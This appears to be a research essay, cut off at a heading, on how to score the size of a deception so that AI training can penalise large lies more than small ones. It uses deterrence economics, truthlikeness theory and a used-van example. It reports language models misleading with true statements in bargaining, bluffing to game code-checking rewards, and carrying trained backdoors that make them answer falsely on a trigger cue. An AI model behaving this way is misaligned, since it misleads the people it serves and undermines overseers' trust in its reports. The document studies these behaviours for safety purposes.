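# Measuring how bad a lie is in order to set graded penalties

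## Why a graded penalty needs a measure of size

A graded penalty for deception is a rule in the training of an AI system that subtracts more from the system's reward for a large deception than for a small one, just as criminal law sets a longer sentence for robbery than for shoplifting. The economics of law enforcement provides a reason to prefer a graded penalty to a flat one. A graded penalty also requires a way to put a number on each deception, which is harder to find. The size of a deception could be measured in four ways. Factual distance is how far the content of a statement is from the facts. Belief shift is how much further from the truth the listener's beliefs are after the statement than before it. Harm is the loss the listener suffers because of the deception, compared with a stated alternative. The stakes are the loss the listener would suffer by acting on the statement, whether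 or not she does.

### Lies, deception and misleading truths

A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false but presents as true. Deception is causing a listener to hold a false belief. A lie can deceive, and so can an omission or a misleading truth, which is a literally true statement that leads the listener to a false belief.

Everyday speech often treats lying and deceiving as the same thing. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) distinguishes them using a model with two players, a sender who knows the state of the world and a receiver who does not. Some messages have an accepted meaning, which is a set of possible states. For example, "The score is above 40" means the set of all states in which the score is above 40. A message is a lie if the actual state is outside its set and true if the actual state is inside it. A true message is the whole truth if its set contains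 only the actual state. This test depends on the words, their accepted meaning and what the sender believes, but not on how the receiver interprets them.

Deception does depend on the receiver. Sobel calls a message deceptive if it leaves her beliefs further from the truth than some other message the sender could have sent. Formally, her beliefs after the deceptive message are a blend of the beliefs the other message would have produced and beliefs that give the truth no chance. With only two possible states, say a sound engine and a faulty one, this means the deceptive message leaves her with a lower probability on the true state than the other message would have.

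Because this definition compares a message with the others that could have been sent, a seller who keeps quiet about a fault he could have mentioned deceives the buyer, even though her beliefs have not changed. His silence would not count as deception if the baseline were the buyer's prior beliefs. Sobel considers this baseline but rejects it, partly because it can classify a message as deceptive when it has no influence on the receiver's beliefs.

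Lying and deceiving can each occur without the other. Sellers exaggerate claims about their products, and referees exaggerate in letters of recommendation. If readers expect the exaggeration and discount it, the claims are lies that deceive nobody, usually called puffery. A speaker can also choose true statements in order to mislead, which is known as paltering. Sobel distinguishes both lying and deception from damage, which a message causes when it leads the receiver to a worse decision than another message would have. A doctor who holds back the details of a terminal diagnosis may deceive a patient without making her worse off. Sobel does prove that every lie is damaging under demanding conditions, where the receiver believes whatever she hears and every false message changes what she does.

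Current models often mislead with true statements. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models haggled over groceries such as rice and cooking oil, often with only one side knowing both parties' price limits. Another model scored the informed side's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant "misleading but technically true" and 2 meant withholding information without lying. Across five models, the informed side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 when only it knew both limits. Outright lies were rare, so a penalty that falls only on lies would miss much of this conduct. The scale also ranks kinds of conduct without measuring their size, so a lie about one cent and a lie about a dollar both score 0.

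### How a penalty enters training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program or another model gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward is profit and lies bring profit, training makes lies more likely. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained bargaining agents on financial gain, the agents struck better deals and became less honest. The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for dishonesty from the reward. An LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's output, reads the conversation and gives a severity score, which is a number or grade for how bad the deception is. A penalty schedule converts that score into a penalty, and the training reward becomes the task reward minus the penalty. A lie that closes a sale can then receive a lower reward than an honest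 answer that loses it.

A graded penalty can work. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to play a seller who wants a buyer to view a house. They scored deception by how far the buyer's beliefs about the house moved away from the truth. Their most successful run, which aimed to minimize deception, scored 0.11 on deception, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version of the model. Its average task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Another run, which used a different algorithm and aimed for both task success and low deception, scored 0.29 on deception and 0.41 on the task. Abdulhai and colleagues do not regard the loss in task performance as significant, and results varied widely between conversations, but the drop of a quarter in average reward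 suggests that honesty reduced performance in this task.

The size of a penalty can steer a model only if training responds to expected rewards. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives good evidence that it does. In one task, a model has to say whether a program is correct. The answer "correct" always earns b, because no test can confirm it. The answer "buggy" earns r, but only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails. If the model finds such an input with probability p, then on a buggy program the honest answer is worth p × r on average, and bluffing by answering "correct" is worth b. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started with p × r above b ended with the model bluffing. In six of the seven, some rewards were low enough that every run collapsed into bluffing. Comparing p × r with b is a less reliable guide when the two are close.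 Some runs that started with p × r slightly below b stayed honest, because the model got better at finding bugs before bluffing took over. So it is reasonable to treat a trained model as if it compared expected rewards, with some caution when they are nearly equal.

### Marginal deterrence

The simplest penalty schedule imposes the maximum penalty for every deception. The economist Gary Becker made a serious argument for this approach to crime in 1968, and *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) restates it. The expected penalty is the chance of punishment times its size, so a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters like a $100 fine that is certain. If a penalty is below the maximum, the authorities could raise it and spend less on catching offenders, which would keep the expected penalty the same and achieve the same deterrence for less money.

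The best-known reply comes from Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970. People who have decided to offend still choose which offense to commit. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. If the law executes people for both minor assault and murder, it gives an assailant no reason to stop short of murder. Such penalties lack what Stigler called marginal deterrence, which means giving people who offend anyway a reason to choose the lesser offense. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace the idea to Beccaria and Bentham in the eighteenth century.

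Reducing the penalty for a small lie can lead an AI agent to tell it instead of a large one. Suppose an agent can tell the truth and gain nothing, tell a small lie and gain 3, or tell a large lie and gain 5. The judge catches 40% of lies of either size, and the largest possible penalty is 6. If both lies carry the maximum, each has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. The small lie is then worth 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 and the large lie 5 − 2.4 = 2.6, so the agent tells the large lie. If the penalty for the small lie is cut to 0.5 and the other stays at 6, the small lie's expected penalty falls to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The small lie is now worth 2.8 and the large lie still 2.6, so the agent tells the small lie.

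Any penalty below 1 for the small lie would have the same result. The limit of 1 depends on the agent's gains, the detection rate and the penalty of 6 on the large lie, but not on the listener's losses. The agent's gains don't determine which lie the developer should want it to prefer. The example specifies which lie is small and which is large, but in a real training run somebody has to decide that, and a scoring mistake would lead the agent to prefer the worse lie.

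Polinsky and Shavell analyze a two-offense model with the same structure. The worse offense carries the maximum fine, and the fine for the lesser one is below the level that would make offenders pay, on average, for the harm they do. They also explain that marginal deterrence follows automatically if the expected penalty equals the harm at every level. If each gallon of pollution does $100 of harm, a polluter who dumps five gallons instead of one expects to pay $500 instead of $100, and so has the right incentive at each gallon. With a 40% chance of detection, the fine for $100 of harm would have to be $250. Setting fines this way requires a measure of the amount of harm, not just a ranking of the offenses.

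Developers need graded penalties only when the largest penalty they can impose cannot deter every lie. If the ceiling in the example were 13 instead of 6, a flat penalty of 13 would leave the small lie worth −2.2 and the large lie worth −0.2, and the agent would tell neither. A flat penalty of 6 would also deter both lies if the developer caught more than five lies in six.

In law, the offender's wealth limits the fine, but in training a developer can make the penalty as large as they like. The practical limit is the risk of mistakenly penalizing honest behavior. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace in which language models write product listings and the platform sees only customer complaints, some of them unfounded. If the penalty is proportional to complaints, making it severe enough to deter liars also does more damage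 to honest sellers' reputations. The paper's solution is to forgive complaints up to the background rate and penalize only the excess.

That was a reputation system, not a training run, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one honest answer in ten. With a penalty of 13, an honest agent then loses 1.3 per answer on average, and the large lie stays more attractive than the truth until the penalty passes about 16.7. Too strong an incentive for honesty can also distort the answers. When Bottman and Oblomkov made the honest answer on buggy programs worth three times the bluff, their two code models started calling about half of the correct programs buggy.

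Two results further qualify the case for grading. For the first, *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (Shavell, 1992) shows that steeper grading helps when people choose among harmful acts, but the result assumes that all the acts are equally likely to be caught. If the authorities can direct their effort at particular acts, the best penalties are equal, and differences in the chance of detection steer people toward less harmful acts. In the two-lie example, the developer could keep both penalties at 6 and catch 40% of large lies but only 5% of small ones. The small lie would then be worth 2.7 and the large one 2.6.

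Which assumption fits AI training depends on how the checking works. *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1992) distinguishes monitoring, which cannot vary with the severity of an offense, from investigation, which can. It recommends monitoring and graduated fines for small offenses, and maximum fines with a varying rate of investigation for large ones. Having a judge read every transcript in the same way is close to monitoring, while sending some transcripts on for a second check that takes more work is investigation. Both approaches still face the problem of size, because someone has to decide which lies deserve the closer look.

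The second qualification is that the best schedule may leave some very minor acts unpunished. *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) reaches this conclusion by assuming one monitoring rate for all acts. It also finds that the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm for less harmful acts. For more harmful acts, the answer depends on what monitoring costs compared with prosecution and punishment. Applied to deception, the result would mean leaving the smallest lies unpunished so that the agent has a reason to choose them over larger ones, which is awkward for a developer who wants a model that never lies.

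Lowering the penalty for small lies can lead the agent to tell one it would otherwise have avoided. Suppose that in a different conversation no large lie is available and the small lie gains only 2. With a penalty of 6 the lie is worth −0.4, so the agent tells the truth, but with the discounted penalty of 0.5 it is worth 1.8, so the agent lies. In Bond and Hagerty's model, where enforcement staff cannot grow at short notice, some grading is always better than none during a crime wave, but maximum penalties are often better when crime is low. If the analogy holds, grading is better suited to a model that lies often than to one that is already mostly honest.

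Some evidence suggests that grading works on people. Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, combined sentencing data for American prison inmates with 50 years of state-level data and found that steeper sanctions go with less severe crimes. This is a correlation, and it concerns human offenders, so the argument for AI systems still rests mainly on the payoff arithmetic.

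### The used van

A single sale shows how hard it is to measure the size of a lie. A seller offers a used van for $9,000. The van is worth $12,000 to the buyer if the engine is sound and $4,000 if it is faulty. The seller knows the engine is faulty. Before he says anything about the van, the buyer thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the engine is sound. The van's expected value to her is therefore 0.6 × $12,000 + 0.4 × $4,000 = $8,800, so she would decline. She will buy if her probability rises above 0.625.

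Here are four things the seller might say, each in a separate conversation that starts from the same beliefs.

1. "The engine is sound." The buyer's probability rises to 0.9, which makes the van worth $11,200 to her on average, and she buys it.
2. "It has had one owner." It has had five. The buyer is holding the registration papers and does not believe him. Her view of the engine stays where it was and she declines. The number of owners was worth only $100 to her anyway.
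3. "It passed its inspection." This is true, but the inspection took place before the fault developed. The buyer's probability rises to 0.85, which makes the van worth $10,800 to her on average, and she buys it.
4. "The engine is sound," again, but to a buyer whose bank requires an inspection before it will lend. Her probability also rises to 0.9. The inspection then finds the fault, and she does not buy.

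The seller's claim about the owners is a lie that deceives nobody, while his claim about the inspection is not a lie but deceives the buyer into taking a van with a faulty engine. A penalty on lies alone would apply to the first claim but not the second. A flat penalty on deception would fix this, but it would be the same for "the engine is sound" whether the buyer drove the faulty van home or her bank's inspector stopped the sale. The seller says the same words and knows the same facts in both cases, and only the outcome differs. The four measures differ on whether the outcome should count, among other points, and they rank the seller's statements in different orders.

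## Distance between the statement and the truth

Factual distance takes less information to compute than the other three measures. A judge who knows that the van has had five owners can score "It has had one owner" without finding out what the buyer believed or what she did next. The measure also matches the ordinary intuition that claiming four owners would be a smaller lie than claiming one.

### Numbers

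The simplest measure for a number is the absolute error, the difference between the number stated and the true one. The ownership lie has an absolute error of 4. Suppose the seller also says that the van has done 60,000 miles when it has done 90,000. That error is 30,000, thousands of times larger than the error in the ownership lie, and it would be larger still in kilometers. Absolute errors can therefore only rank lies about the same quantity, such as two lies about mileage.

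Dividing the error by the true value gives the relative error, which has no units. The mileage lie then scores 0.33 and the ownership lie 0.8, so the order reverses. But relative error treats overstatement and understatement differently. Claiming ten services when the van has had two gives a relative error of 8/2 = 4, while claiming two when it has had ten gives 8/10 = 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio of claimed to true value treats both as errors by a factor of five, but it is undefined when either number is zero, as in a claim that the van has had no accidents.

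Relative error can also depend on the units when a scale has an arbitrary zero. If a seller says an engine runs at 90°C when it runs at 110°C, the relative error is 18%. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 194 and 230, and the relative error is 16%.

Another option is to divide the error by the range of possible values. If the judge assumes that a van can have between one and five owners, the ownership lie scores 4/4 = 1, the highest possible score. If the range runs from one to ten, the same lie scores 4/9 = 0.44. Neither the statement nor the facts determine which range is right.

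The choice of measure matters most for extreme claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives the example of the number of planets, which is eight. "Nine" is false but much closer to the truth than "nine billion". The second claim is about nine billion times as wrong as the first by absolute error, but about 177 times as wrong by the logarithm of the ratio between the claimed number and the true one. Both measures rank the claims in the same order, but if penalties were proportional to error, the gap between the two penalties would be far larger under absolute error.

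### What people treat as a bigger lie

The economics paper *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018) distinguishes three dimensions of a lie's size, of which only the first is factual distance. The outcome dimension is the distance between the report and the truth. The payoff dimension is how much the liar gains, not how much the listener loses, so it does not measure harm. The likelihood dimension is how probable the reported outcome was in advance, so claiming to have drawn a rare number is a bigger lie than claiming to have drawn a common one.

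In an experiment by Gneezy and colleagues, each participant randomly picked a number from a known distribution. She could then report any number, and her payment depended only on the report. The most common lie was to report the maximum, but some participants lied partially, choosing a false number that paid less than the maximum. More participants lied partially when the experimenter could not verify the number picked than when the experimenter could. Partial lying also increased when the highest number was less likely.

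If distance were all that held people back, it should not matter whether the experimenter could see the true number, because the distance is the same either way. It does matter, probably because people also want to look honest. A middling number arouses less suspicion than the top one, especially if the top one is rare, but this helps a liar little when the experimenter can check, since any false report then exposes her. Partial lying is therefore weak evidence that people think distance itself makes a lie bad.

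Ranking lies by distance can also reverse their ranking by payoff. In *Big and Small Lies*, Geraldes, Heinicke and Kim asked participants to toss a coin and roll a die in private and report both results. Participants earned 15 points for reporting heads or 7 for tails, plus the number they reported for the die, with each point worth half a euro. Reporting heads instead of tails gained 8 points, while the largest possible lie about the die, reporting a six after rolling a one, gained 5. The coin lie is therefore larger by payoff, but it is only one step from the true outcome, while the largest die lie is five steps away.

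Geraldes and colleagues call the lie about the coin the big lie. More of their participants lied about the die than about the coin, but there was significantly more lying about the coin once the size of the lies was taken into account. They also review two meta-studies, covering 90 studies and 565 experiments, which both found that raising the payoff generally made little difference to how much people lied. The larger meta-study found that more people lied about dice than about coins, although the level of lying was the same on average. It attributes this to some people being willing to tell a small lie about a die but not the all-or-nothing lie that a coin requires.

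A cleaner test of distance would keep the gain from lying constant, as Lundquist, Ellingsen and colleagues (2009) did in *The Aversion to Lying* with 278 students in Stockholm. Each student took a test and received a score from 1 to 100 based on rank. Students acting as sellers could then send a message about their score to a buyer, who decided whether to offer a fixed-payment contract. The buyer profited if the seller's score was above a pass mark of 70 and lost money otherwise. Sellers with scores of 65 and 10 both had a reason to claim more than 70 and gained the same amount from a contract, but the seller with 10 had to tell a larger lie.

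Sellers closer to the pass mark lied more often. Each additional point on the test raised the probability of lying by about 0.4 percentage points, so a seller who scored 60 was roughly 16 percentage points more likely to lie than one who scored 20. In a questionnaire, 88% of the students agreed that they were less inclined to lie the bigger the lie had to be in order to be believed.

The behavioral evidence is not strong. The effect was significant at the 5% level in the basic analysis but only at the 10% level after controls for gender and university. It was not significant among students from the Stockholm School of Economics, who made up about half the sample. Lundquist and colleagues also acknowledge that people who do well on such a test may differ in honesty from those who do badly, which would produce the same pattern even if people had no aversion to large lies.

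They measure a lie's size as the distance from the seller's true score to the pass mark, which is the smallest lie that could win a contract. A seller who scored 65 and claims 95 has lied by 30 points but needed to lie by only about 5. Neither number measures the buyer's loss, which is the same whether the seller scored 65 or 10. The experiment gives some evidence that distance affects how reluctant people are to lie, but a penalty schedule may need to reflect how lies affect listeners.

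### Statements that are not numbers

A statement such as "The engine is sound" has no numerical error, so researchers often score such statements as simply right or wrong. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) gives a false answer 1 and a correct one 0. In one experiment, it instead gives 9 to a deceiving lie, 6 to a less deceiving one and 3 to gibberish. These grades rank the answers, but the equal steps between them are a convention. A distance measure would have to derive the steps from the content of the statements.

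Since the 1960s, philosophers have studied closeness to the truth under the name "truthlikeness". Karl Popper wanted to explain how science can make progress even when it replaces one false theory with another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he compared theories by everything that logically follows from them. A theory's true consequences are its truth content, and its false consequences are its falsity content. One theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more truth content without more falsity content, or less falsity content without less truth content.

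In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. The van shows why. Compare these claims:

- "It has had one owner."
- "It has had one owner and it passed its inspection."
- "It has had one owner and the engine is sound."

Suppose someone falsely claims to own a van, and the van did pass its inspection. Adding "and it passed its inspection" gives the claim a new true consequence, that the van passed. But it also gives the claim a new false consequence, the combined statement itself, so the longer claim does not count as closer to the truth than the ownership claim alone.

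The bare ownership claim ought to be closer to the truth than the claim that adds a second lie about the engine, but Popper's definition does not rank it as closer. The bare claim has less falsity content but also less truth content. The two-lie claim implies that "either the van has not had one owner, or the engine is sound", which does not follow from the ownership claim alone. This implication is true because the van has had five owners. A judge using the definition therefore could not say that two lies are worse than one.

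Comparing truth content alone avoids this result, but it favors false claims that assert more, because they have more true consequences. It ranks "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". If penalties were based on this measure, a liar could reduce his penalty by adding more lies.

Tichý proposed comparing possible states of the world instead, which in a simple case means counting errors over a list of basic facts. Suppose the weather can be hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, and it is in fact hot, rainy and windy. "Cold, rainy, windy" then has one error, "cold, dry, windy" has two, and "cold, dry, still" has three. This matches most people's judgment, and an LLM judge could easily apply it.

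Statements that leave some facts open need a further rule. One proposal averages the number of errors across all the possibilities a statement allows. Saying nothing about the weather allows all eight possibilities, which average 1.5 errors. "Hot, rainy, still" is false but has only one error, so it scores better than saying nothing.

That ranking may suit science, where a detailed theory with one mistake can be more useful than a true statement with no content. It does not suit a penalty for deception, because a model could improve its score by inventing details instead of admitting that it doesn't know. A developer could instead count the errors in each possibility that the statement allows and use the lowest count as the score. Every true statement then scores zero, however vague it is.

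### Miller's objection

Miller's best-known objection to counting errors is that the count depends on the vocabulary. He introduced two new weather words. The weather is "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, minnesotan and arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so the new vocabulary can describe every state that the old one can.

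| Ordinary description | Errors | Description in the new words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 0 | Hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The claim with the fewest errors in ordinary words has the most in the new words, and vice versa. There is no logical reason to dismiss "minnesotan" as an artificial compound. Someone who started with the new words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan", and "rainy" would then look like the compound.

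The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two replies. One is that some properties really are basic and distance should be counted using those. The philosopher David Armstrong held that developed science is the best guide to which properties are basic. But people who do not yet know the basic properties cannot tell which of two claims is closer to the truth, even when they have some evidence about the weather.

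The other reply denies that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. "Hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" differ in one respect, while their supposed translations differ in three. If the distances between possibilities are part of their identity, the translations must fail. This removes the contradiction but has a serious drawback. Two groups of forecasters could have the same evidence and make seemingly equivalent forecasts, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it, with no common standard for comparing them.

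A developer who wants to penalize lies does not need to settle what is basic in nature. They could write a list of facts about used vans and count errors on that list. This is the most practical reply to Miller, but ordinary facts can produce the same reversal. Suppose the seller is describing the van by telephone, and its engine warning light is on, as it should be with a faulty engine. He could tell either of these lies:

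- "The engine is sound, but the warning light is on."
- "The engine is sound, and the warning light is off."

The number of errors in a lie can depend on which facts are counted. Suppose an engine is faulty and its warning light is on. One lie is that the engine is sound and the light is on, and a second is that the engine is sound and the light is off. If we count errors about whether the engine is sound and whether the light is on, the first lie has one error and the second has two. If we instead count errors about whether the engine is sound and whether the light is working correctly, the first lie has two errors and the second has one, because a working light would be off when the engine is sound. A buyer might ask about either pair of facts.

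The number of errors also depends on how finely the list divides the facts. "The engine is sound" counts as one error if the list has a single entry for the engine, but it could count as four if the pistons, valves, oil pump and timing belt have separate entries. The developer can prevent this by giving each entry a weight, but the weights would have to be based on something else, such as how much each fact matters to a buyer, and the measure would no longer depend only on distance.

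### Distance from what the speaker believes

How far a statement is from the facts does not determine whether it is a lie. Suppose a seller says his van has had one owner, and believes it because a clerk left four names off the registration papers. His statement is off by four owners, but he has not lied. Another seller tells a buyer that his engine is sound, though he believes it is faulty because a mechanic misread a test. He has lied, but the engine is sound, so the factual distance is zero.

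A penalty based on a statement's distance from the facts would punish the honest seller, who believed his false statement, but not the liar, whose statement happened to be true. Measuring distance from what the speaker believes corrects both errors, because the honest seller scores zero and the liar's statement contradicts his belief. The problem does not arise in Sobel's model, where the sender always knows the true state. *Can LLMs Lie?* limits the problem by counting a false answer as a lie only on questions where the language model knows the right answer and has an incentive to give a wrong one.

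Speakers are often unsure of the truth, which makes the distance harder to calculate. Suppose a seller thinks there is a 70% chance that the van has had one owner and a 30% chance that it has had five. A statement can be scored by averaging its distance from each possibility, weighted by the seller's probabilities. "One owner" then scores 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, although it is his honest best guess, and "five owners" scores 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. To give the honest answer zero, the judge has to subtract the lowest score any answer could get, which is 1.2 here. "Five owners" then scores 1.6.

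A speaker can also state a probability. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, contrasts measures of truthlikeness, which rank propositions, with the Brier score, which evaluates probabilities. For a single claim, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A seller who says he is 90% sure that a faulty engine is sound scores 0.9² = 0.81.

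The same formula can compare the stated probability with the speaker's private one. If the seller privately puts the chance at 5%, the score is (0.9 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.72. If he is 90% sure, the score is zero. The judge therefore has to know what the speaker believes, which is hard to establish for a person and harder to define for a language model.

### Asking the model what it believes

The most direct approach is to ask the model, as Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) did in *Confidently Deceptive*. They had language models answer questions and then rate each answer in two ways. Belief is the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is factually correct. Commitment is its confidence in defending the answer if challenged, regardless of whether it is true. Each rating had ten categories, scored from 0.05 to 0.95. Belief ran from "almost certainly incorrect" to "almost certainly correct",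 and commitment from "barely defensible" to "fully committed defense". The gap is commitment minus belief, so it is positive when the model rates its confidence in defending an answer higher than the probability that the answer is correct.

Asad and colleagues ran their main experiments on three open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, using three sets of test questions. An LLM judge labeled each response as deceptive or not without seeing the ratings. When the models were told to give false answers, average belief in the deceptive responses was low, between 0.05 and about 0.12, while commitment was higher. On a set of ethical dilemmas, Qwen averaged 0.44 for commitment and 0.07 for belief when told to give a false answer that appeared honest, a gap of about 0.36.

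A gap also appeared when models were not told to lie. Two of the question sets put models under pressure or gave them conflicting goals, and some responses were deceptive even when the prompt asked for a correct answer or did not mention correctness. For Qwen and GLM, the average gap was positive among deceptive responses (0.03 to 0.31) and negative among the others in all eight comparisons. When the two models rated the answers later in a fresh conversation, they still gave the deceptive ones lower belief (0.16 to 0.56) than the others (0.77 to 0.81), so the low ratings were not just a reaction to the original prompt.

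Belief alone separated deceptive responses from the rest better than the gap did. Asad and colleagues measured the separation as the chance that a random deceptive response looks more suspicious than a random non-deceptive one, so guessing would score 0.5. When the prompts did not ask for false answers, low belief scored 0.88 and 0.86 for Qwen on the two question sets, and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM. Low commitment scored 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen. A score of 0.99 came from an analysis that also included prompts that asked for false answers, and differences between the prompts may explain part of it.

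Detecting a lie is a different task from measuring its size, and the gap between commitment and belief is a poor measure of size. A seller who knows that a van has had five owners would be equally certain that "four owners" and "one owner" are false. If he would also defend both claims equally firmly, they have the same gap, although one is off by one owner and the other by four. The gap also depends on how the lie is told. Adding an instruction to express maximum certainty raised Qwen's gap on the ethical dilemmas from 0.36 to 0.80, almost entirely by raising commitment, although the demand for a false answer had not changed. A lie that the model rates as both "barely defensible" and "almost certainly incorrect" would have a gap of zero.

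Commitment may also be relevant to severity if it helps predict how a lie affects the listener, which is separate from the lie's distance from the truth or from the speaker's belief. In 78% of comparisons between two deceptive responses to the same prompt, people said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. The responses also differed in other ways, so this does not show that commitment caused the preference.

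The ratings are also only self-reports. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever the message contained an irrelevant cue, such as a female name. With that cue, versions of Gemma and Qwen gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. The Qwen version's ratings distinguished false answers from correct ones no better than guessing. A penalty based on distance from reported belief would treat these answers almost as honest mistakes. That may accurately describe the models' state, but they answered the same questions correctly without the cue and had been deliberately trained to give the false answers.

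### Scoring the van seller

The seller of the van knows all the relevant facts, so his statements are as far from his beliefs as they are from the truth. In the scores below, the engine is either sound or faulty, and the ownership lie appears on three scales.

| Statement | Steps from the truth | Share of range, one to five owners | Share of range, one to ten owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The engine is sound" (she buys) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
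| 2. "It has had one owner" | 4 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 3. "It passed its inspection" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. "The engine is sound" (the bank's inspection stops the sale) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Depending on the scale, the ownership lie is four times as large as the engine lie, the same size, or less than half as large. Even the lowest of these scores is high for a claim that the buyer did not believe and that concerned a fact worth $100 to her. The engine lie scores the same whether or not the bank's inspector catches it. This is reasonable if the penalty is for what the seller said, but it means factual distance can't be used to distinguish a completed deception from a failed one.

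The measure errs most clearly on the seller's remark that the van passed inspection. The remark is true, so its distance is zero, although it persuaded the buyer to take the faulty van. Asking the seller what he believes would not help, because he is certain that the van passed. A model that misleads with true statements, as the bargaining models of Miceli-Barone and colleagues often did, would receive no penalty.

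Measuring distance from the whole truth does not solve this problem. For example, the relevant facts might be that the engine is faulty, the van passed its inspection, and it has had more than one owner. If the seller says nothing, the average number of errors across the possibilities he leaves open is 1.5. If he says only that the van passed its inspection, he gets one fact right and leaves two open, so the average falls to 1. The misleading remark therefore scores better than silence, even though the buyer would not have been willing to buy the van if the seller had said nothing.

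## Change in what the listener believes

The seller's remark about the inspection scored zero for factual distance because it was true. To detect that it misled the buyer, a judge has to look at how her beliefs changed. She put the probability that the engine was sound at 0.6 before the seller spoke and at 0.85 afterwards. The engine was faulty, so she ended up further from the truth. The size of that change is the belief shift, which a judge can compute in four steps.

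1. List the facts the listener cares about and write 1 beside each true one and 0 beside each false one.
2. Record the probability she gives to each fact before the speaker says anything.
3. Record the probabilities again after he has spoken.
4. Add up how far each set of probabilities is from the truth, and subtract the earlier total from the later one.

Here are the results when the list has one entry, "the engine is sound", which is false.

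| Statement | Her probability before | Her probability after | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The engine is sound" (she buys) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 2. "It has had one owner" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3. "It passed its inspection" | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 4. "The engine is sound" (the bank's inspection stops the sale) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The misleading truth now scores almost as high as the lie about the engine. Adding the number of owners to the list would not change the score for the lie about ownership, because the buyer had the registration papers and did not believe it.

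The judge has to take the second reading straight after the statement. With statement 4, the buyer's probability drops to about zero once the bank's inspector finds the fault. A judge who waited until then would record a shift of −0.6, which would give the seller's lie the best score of the four statements.

### Two ways to count the change

Abdulhai and colleagues, who trained the house-selling model described earlier, compare two versions of this measure. Their buyer cares whether the house is big, is in a quiet neighborhood, and has a garage, a basement and a backyard. Each time the seller speaks, a language model estimates which of these five things the buyer now believes.

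One version, "deceptive regret", counts how many beliefs changed at each turn, in either direction, and averages over the seller's turns. The other, "belief misalignment", counts how many beliefs were wrong at the end, subtracts the number that were wrong at the start, and divides by the number of turns. If b₀ is the list of her beliefs at the start, bₜ the list after turn t, and n the number of turns, then:

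- deceptive regret = (1/n) × the sum over all turns of |bₜ − bₜ₋₁|
- belief misalignment = (1/n) × (|truth − bₙ| − |truth − b₀|)

The bars mean adding up the differences across all the facts on the list.

The regret formula does not include the true facts, so regret cannot distinguish a lie from an honest correction. In one sample conversation, the house is big and quiet and has a backyard, but it has no garage or basement. The buyer starts out believing it has all five features, so two of her beliefs are false. The seller tells her the truth about everything, and she ends with no false beliefs. Misalignment is (0 − 2)/3 = −0.67, a good score for an honest seller. Regret is (2 + 3 + 1)/3 = 2, near the top of the usual range of 0 to 2.5 for these conversations.

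Only two of the six belief changes in that regret score came from corrections, when the simulated buyer gave up the garage and the basement. The other four came from her dropping and then regaining her beliefs about the backyard and the quiet neighborhood. She stopped believing the neighborhood was quiet after the seller told her it was very quiet. Such fluctuations in the middle of a conversation don't affect misalignment, but an error in the first or last reading directly affects its score.

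An earlier version of regret, from *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024), did take account of the truth. It compares how well the listener does after the conversation with how well she would have done by acting on her prior beliefs, where doing well can mean holding accurate beliefs or succeeding at a task. An honest correction therefore counts in the speaker's favor. The later paper's unsigned regret is a weaker alternative to belief misalignment than this original version would have been.

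Both formulas also divide by the number of turns, which is questionable in a measure of size. Suppose the lie about the engine adds 0.3 to the buyer's error in a conversation where the seller speaks once. If he adds two remarks about the weather, the lie's score drops to 0.1. Abdulhai and colleagues do not always follow the formula. In their sample conversation about a laptop, a support agent never states a falsehood but leaves the customer with three wrong beliefs out of five. The reported misalignment is 0.6, which is three divided by five. Dividing by the agent's seven replies would give at most 0.43.

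### How well the scores match human judgment

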